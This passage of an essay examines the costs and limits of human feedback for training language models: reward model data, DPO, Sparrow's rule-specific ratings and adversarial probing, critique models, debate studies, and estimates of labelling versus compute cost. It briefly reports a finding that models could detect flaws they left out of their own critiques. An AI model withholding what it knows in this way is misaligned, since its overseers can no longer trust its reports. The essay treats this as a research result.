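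Reward models need so much data partly because they must be able to score any possible answer. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal et al., 2024) calls the amount of feedback needed for an accurate reward model impractical. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 33 trillion sequences of just three tokens. Any affordable dataset covers a tiny fraction of possible answers, so the reward model must extrapolate to the rest, and its scores are sometimes badly wrong. The count overstates the problem, since most of those sequences are nonsense and a pretrained model has already learned a lot about language. But the sparse coverage helps explain why doubling the number of labels added only about one percentage point of accuracy at OpenAI and Anthropic.

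DPO on a fixed dataset needs no new labels, so a small lab can download NVIDIA's comparisons and start training the same day. The feedback is limited to what the original raters were able to judge, because nobody looks at the new model's answers. If the model develops a fault that the old answers didn't have, the dataset may contain nothing to correct it. A lab that gathers new comparisons before each round of DPO, as Meta did for Llama 3, has the same labelling costs as it would with batched RLHF.

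Having several raters judge each item multiplies the labeling cost but doesn't require more skilled raters. Collecting three labels instead of one adds $1,125,000 for 100,000 training comparisons, but only $22,500 for a test set of 2,000. Meta's experiment with its AI characters suggests that extra labels are most useful in the test set. Majority voting can't correct a mistake that most raters would make, so some researchers have changed the question they ask raters instead.

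### One rule at a time

DeepMind's Sparrow is a chat assistant that can search the web and show its evidence. To train it, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues wrote 23 rules, such as "Do not offer financial advice" (*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, 2022). Each rule was short enough for a rater to understand without reading the others.

In one of their two main tasks, raters chose the best of several replies. When there were four replies, they answered nine other questions before choosing. The first was whether Sparrow should search the web. The other eight were whether each reply was plausible and whether evidence supported it or could support it. DeepMind collected about 50,000 of these comparisons and reused another 23,000 from an earlier project.

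In the other task, a rater received one rule and tried to make Sparrow break it, then reported whether it had. The task produced 14,576 conversations and about 27,500 ratings. If each new comparison and conversation took five minutes, the work would take about 5,400 hours and cost $360,000 at the base rates.

To find out whether specific rules helped, the researchers collected two ratings per rule for each of 1,078 conversations. To avoid fatigue, each rater judged at most five rules per conversation. If this covered all 23 rules, each conversation needed 46 judgments and at least ten readings. Agreement on whether Sparrow had broken any specific harm rule was 0.53 on Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.37 when raters judged the same conversations against one general harm rule.

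The specific rules also reduced the number of conversations needed for training. A classifier given the rule along with the conversation ranked a violation above a non-violation 81% of the time after training on half the data, compared with 77% for a general safety classifier trained on all of it. But both were trained on the same detailed ratings, so a lab would still have to pay for many judgments on each conversation.

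The finished model broke the targeted rule in 8% of conversations where raters tried to make it do so. It did not improve on the rules about stereotypes, microaggressions, insults, and medical and legal advice. Glaese and colleagues suggest that this was partly because they had collected less data on these rules to protect raters from distressing material. That explanation fits insults and stereotypes, which had about 550 ratings each, better than medical advice, which had more ratings than 16 of the other rules. For medical advice, another of their suggestions seems more likely, that Sparrow often found convincing web pages to support its answer.

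For most rules, the limit on data collection is money, because each new rule needs its own conversations and ratings. For the most unpleasant rules, DeepMind limited how much harmful text raters saw and let them skip tasks without penalty. In its surveys, 2.3% of responses after the probing task and 6.2% after the rating task reported a worse effect on well-being than similar work without harmful language. A lab that limits exposure this way has to spread the work over more people or more time.

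Rules also miss harms their writers did not think of. When raters tried to provoke any kind of harm, at least 19 of 566 conversations revealed a kind that no specific rule covered, so a lab that uses specific rules still needs some open-ended testing.

### Written critiques

A rater can also explain what is wrong with an answer. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, used such explanations to train a model that helps other raters find mistakes. The work at OpenAI went through several stages:

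1. People wrote questions about a passage and example answers to them, and the researchers trained a model on these.
2. People judged whether the model's own answers had flaws, described the flaws and wrote improved answers.
3. After further training, people judged whether the model's critiques were valid and helpful.

In one example, the model described a story as set in a medieval kingdom. The critique pointed out that the setting was a video game, and the improved answer placed the kingdom in Minecraft.

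The dataset covers more than 6,000 questions about over 2,000 passages, and includes tens of thousands of critiques, improved answers and ratings. Most passages were under 2,048 tokens, or about 1,500 words, so reading a long one takes about six minutes. At six minutes each, 30,000 tasks would take 3,000 hours and cost about $200,000. The stages must also run in order, because each uses a model trained on the previous one's data.

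Raters who saw the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws in answers. In answers written to mislead, they also found the intended flaws 50% more often. Once trained, the critique model can help with any number of new judgments at little cost.

The experiment measured how many flaws people found, not how often they would choose the better of two answers. Someone who notices more mistakes in both answers may still make the same choice. The raters could also check every criticism against the passage, but a layperson often can't check a criticism of a legal argument. Saunders and colleagues also found signs that even large models could detect flaws that they left out of their criticisms.

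For ordinary texts, money is the main limit, because writing a critique takes longer than choosing between answers. In technical subjects, the limit is again ability, because the people who write and check the first critiques must be able to find the mistakes themselves. Edited answers, which Anthropic and Meta also collected, have the same drawback.

### Debate with human judges

Debate is meant for questions that a rater can't answer alone. Two people or models argue for different answers, and a judge who knows less than they do decides between them. Each side is supposed to expose the other's mistakes.

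*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) shows how much preparation this takes. It describes five weeks of trials before the main experiment with human judges, with 2,362 judgments on 144 questions. Three later experiments brought the total to 4,314 judgments on 247 questions, or about 17 per question. Every experiment needed new questions because a judge can't fairly decide the same one twice.

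Those judgments would take about 720 hours and cost $49,000, assuming ten minutes each. A debate between models would then cost $11.25 per judgment, the same as a WebGPT comparison. A debate between humans would cost $33.75 if the judge and both debaters each spent ten minutes on it. Large labs could afford either, so the main question is whether judges reach the right answer.

The evidence is mixed. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), 19 people took turns as debaters and judges. Debate between people did better than consultancy, in which one expert argues for an answer that may be wrong, but the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04).

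Two earlier studies found no benefit from debate, although both chose their judges carefully. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022) paid 140 people $5 each to take a test on a 3,500-word passage, plus a $3 bonus to each of the 77 who scored above the required 85%. This first test cost $931, or about $12 for each person who passed, and a second, timed test followed. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) kept the best 16 of 32 judges.

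Judges in the 2024 study were less accurate when the debaters were weaker models. Better models may therefore make debate more useful, but a lab can't assume so for subjects where it has no answer key. All four studies used reading questions with known answers, which let the researchers tell when a judge was wrong.

The next table summarizes what each method requires. The last column gives the limit a well-funded lab would probably reach first on everyday subjects.

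| Method | New labels per model update | Acceptable turnaround | Time and skill per judgment | First limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully online RLHF | From 64 to a few thousand | Minutes | 2–3 minutes, ordinary reader | Time |
| Batched RLHF | 4,400 at Anthropic, about 280,000 at Meta | A week or more | 1.5–10 minutes, ordinary reader | Money |
| DPO on a fixed dataset | None | Any | No new judgments | Rater ability |
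| Several raters per item | Three to five times as many | Same as for one rater | Same as for one rater | Money |
| One rule at a time | Some for every rule | A week or more | About 5 minutes, knowledge of one rule | Money |
| Written critiques or edits | Thousands | Weeks, with several stages | 6 minutes or more, good writer | Money |
| Debate | Unknown for training | Weeks, with trials | 10 minutes or more, careful reader | Rater ability |

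In specialist subjects, time often limits data collection before money does, because few labs could recruit the thousands of part-time experts needed to collect the data quickly, however much they paid.

### Are labels cheap or expensive?

Ouyang and colleagues wrote that collecting InstructGPT's data and training on it cost a fraction of what OpenAI had spent on training GPT-3. They gave figures for the computing but not for the cost of the labels. Learning from demonstrations took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and reinforcement learning took 60, together less than 2% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3. (A petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day.)

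The missing labeling cost can be roughly estimated by assuming that each ranking takes ten minutes. If a processor that sustains 30 trillion operations per second costs $2 an hour, a petaflop/s-day of compute costs $1,600.

| Item | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Training GPT-3 | $5.8 million |
| InstructGPT's two final training runs | $104,000 |
| Ranking answers to 51,000 prompts | $574,000 |

On these assumptions, the rankings cost about a tenth as much as training GPT-3, which supports the claim, but more than five times as much as the training runs that used them. OpenAI's summarization project shows the same pattern. Stiennon and colleagues report that reinforcement learning for their largest model took about 320 GPU-days, or about $15,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. Even 2,000 hours of labelling would have cost $135,000.

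Labels can therefore be cheap compared with pretraining but expensive compared with fine-tuning. How their cost compares with pretraining also depends on the size of the dataset. By the earlier estimate, Meta's preference comparisons for Llama 2 cost about as much as pretraining the models.

A much-quoted estimate for 2024 seems to contradict OpenAI's claim. In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Zhu and Kang added up the revenue of large labelling companies, including Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and Labelbox. The total was about 3.1 times the computing cost of leading models released that year, such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B.

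The revenue includes a lot besides data for those models. Scale also sold software and worked for the military. It earned about $150 million from Google in 2024, but none of the six models Zhu and Kang name is Google's. However, vendors' revenue leaves out what labs pay raters they employ directly.

The computing figure is too narrow as well. As the authors say in their footnotes, it covers only the final training runs and excludes earlier research and the cost of building data centres. The estimate is sensitive to both problems:

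adjusted ratio = 3.1 × share of revenue for these models ÷ (all training compute / final-run compute)

If 60% of the revenue came from data for these models, and failed runs and experiments doubled the computing bill, the ratio would fall to 0.93. Both figures are hypothetical but not extreme, so the estimate can't establish that human data cost more than computing overall.

Another of their figures looks wrong. They report that labelling costs grew 88-fold between 2023 and 2024. Scale and Surge together had revenue of about $2.1 billion in 2024, so that growth would imply only $24 million for both in 2023. That total is hard to believe even for Scale alone, which had been supplying OpenAI since 2019. Zhu and Kang say that Mercor's rapid growth largely drove the figure, which suggests they averaged the companies' growth rates instead of measuring growth in the total.

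They also compare labelling and computing costs for two individual models. MiniMax-M1 used about 140,000 training samples and $500,000 of computing, so labels at $100 each would cost $14 million, or 28 times the computing cost. For SkyRL-SQL, a model that writes database queries, they estimate $60,000 for 600 annotations, against $360 of computing. Both comparisons leave out the cost of the base model. The $14 million is an estimate of what human labels would have cost MiniMax-M1's developers, who did not say how much they spent on labelling.

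Even if the ratio of 3.1 were correct, it would not show that preference comparisons are unaffordable, because vendors also sell demonstrations, rubrics and problems with checkable answers. High spending on all of these would show that labs can pay for human work when they think it is worth the price.

### Price or performance?

Labs may also have moved towards AI judges and automatic checks because they worked better. Nobody outside the labs knows how far this move has gone, but published experiments help separate the effect of quality from that of cost. If an experiment uses equal numbers of human and AI labels, a difference in results can't come from one kind being cheaper.

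For summaries, human and AI labels performed almost equally well in Google's test, which used similar numbers of each, so any reason to switch there must be price or speed. For harmlessness, the model trained on AI labels did better, which supports the explanation that teams switch for better performance. Code supports it even more clearly, because running a program is a more reliable test of whether it works than the engineers' preferences were.

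In mathematics, by contrast, training on OpenAI's human labels for individual solution steps beat training on final answers alone by about six points on MATH problems and nine on recent exam questions. Researchers still looked for automatic replacements because human labels were too expensive to produce in large numbers.

In 2022, Bai and colleagues thought human feedback would have the greatest advantage where people's intuitions are easy to express but hard to turn into rules. They suspected that other techniques might be better for making models honest. This distinction fits what happened later with code and factual questions, where search and testing tools can do much of the checking.

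Safety training seems to have changed mainly to save time. Anthropic and OpenAI wanted to be able to change a rule without collecting a new dataset, and cheaper raters would not have solved that problem.

Mercor's rising revenue is further evidence that a shortage of money was not the whole reason labs moved away from comparisons. Labs kept spending more on people while asking them for rubrics and tests, which can grade many answers. Price is still part of the reason, since labs have to weigh a comparison against whatever else the same specialist could produce in half an hour.

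A better test would give human and AI judges the same instructions and equal numbers of comparisons, then have independent experts evaluate the trained models. Collecting enough human comparisons to match the 98,000 synthetic conversations in the fixed-budget study would cost about $550,000 at the base rates. A large lab could easily afford that, but none appears to have published such a test at this scale.
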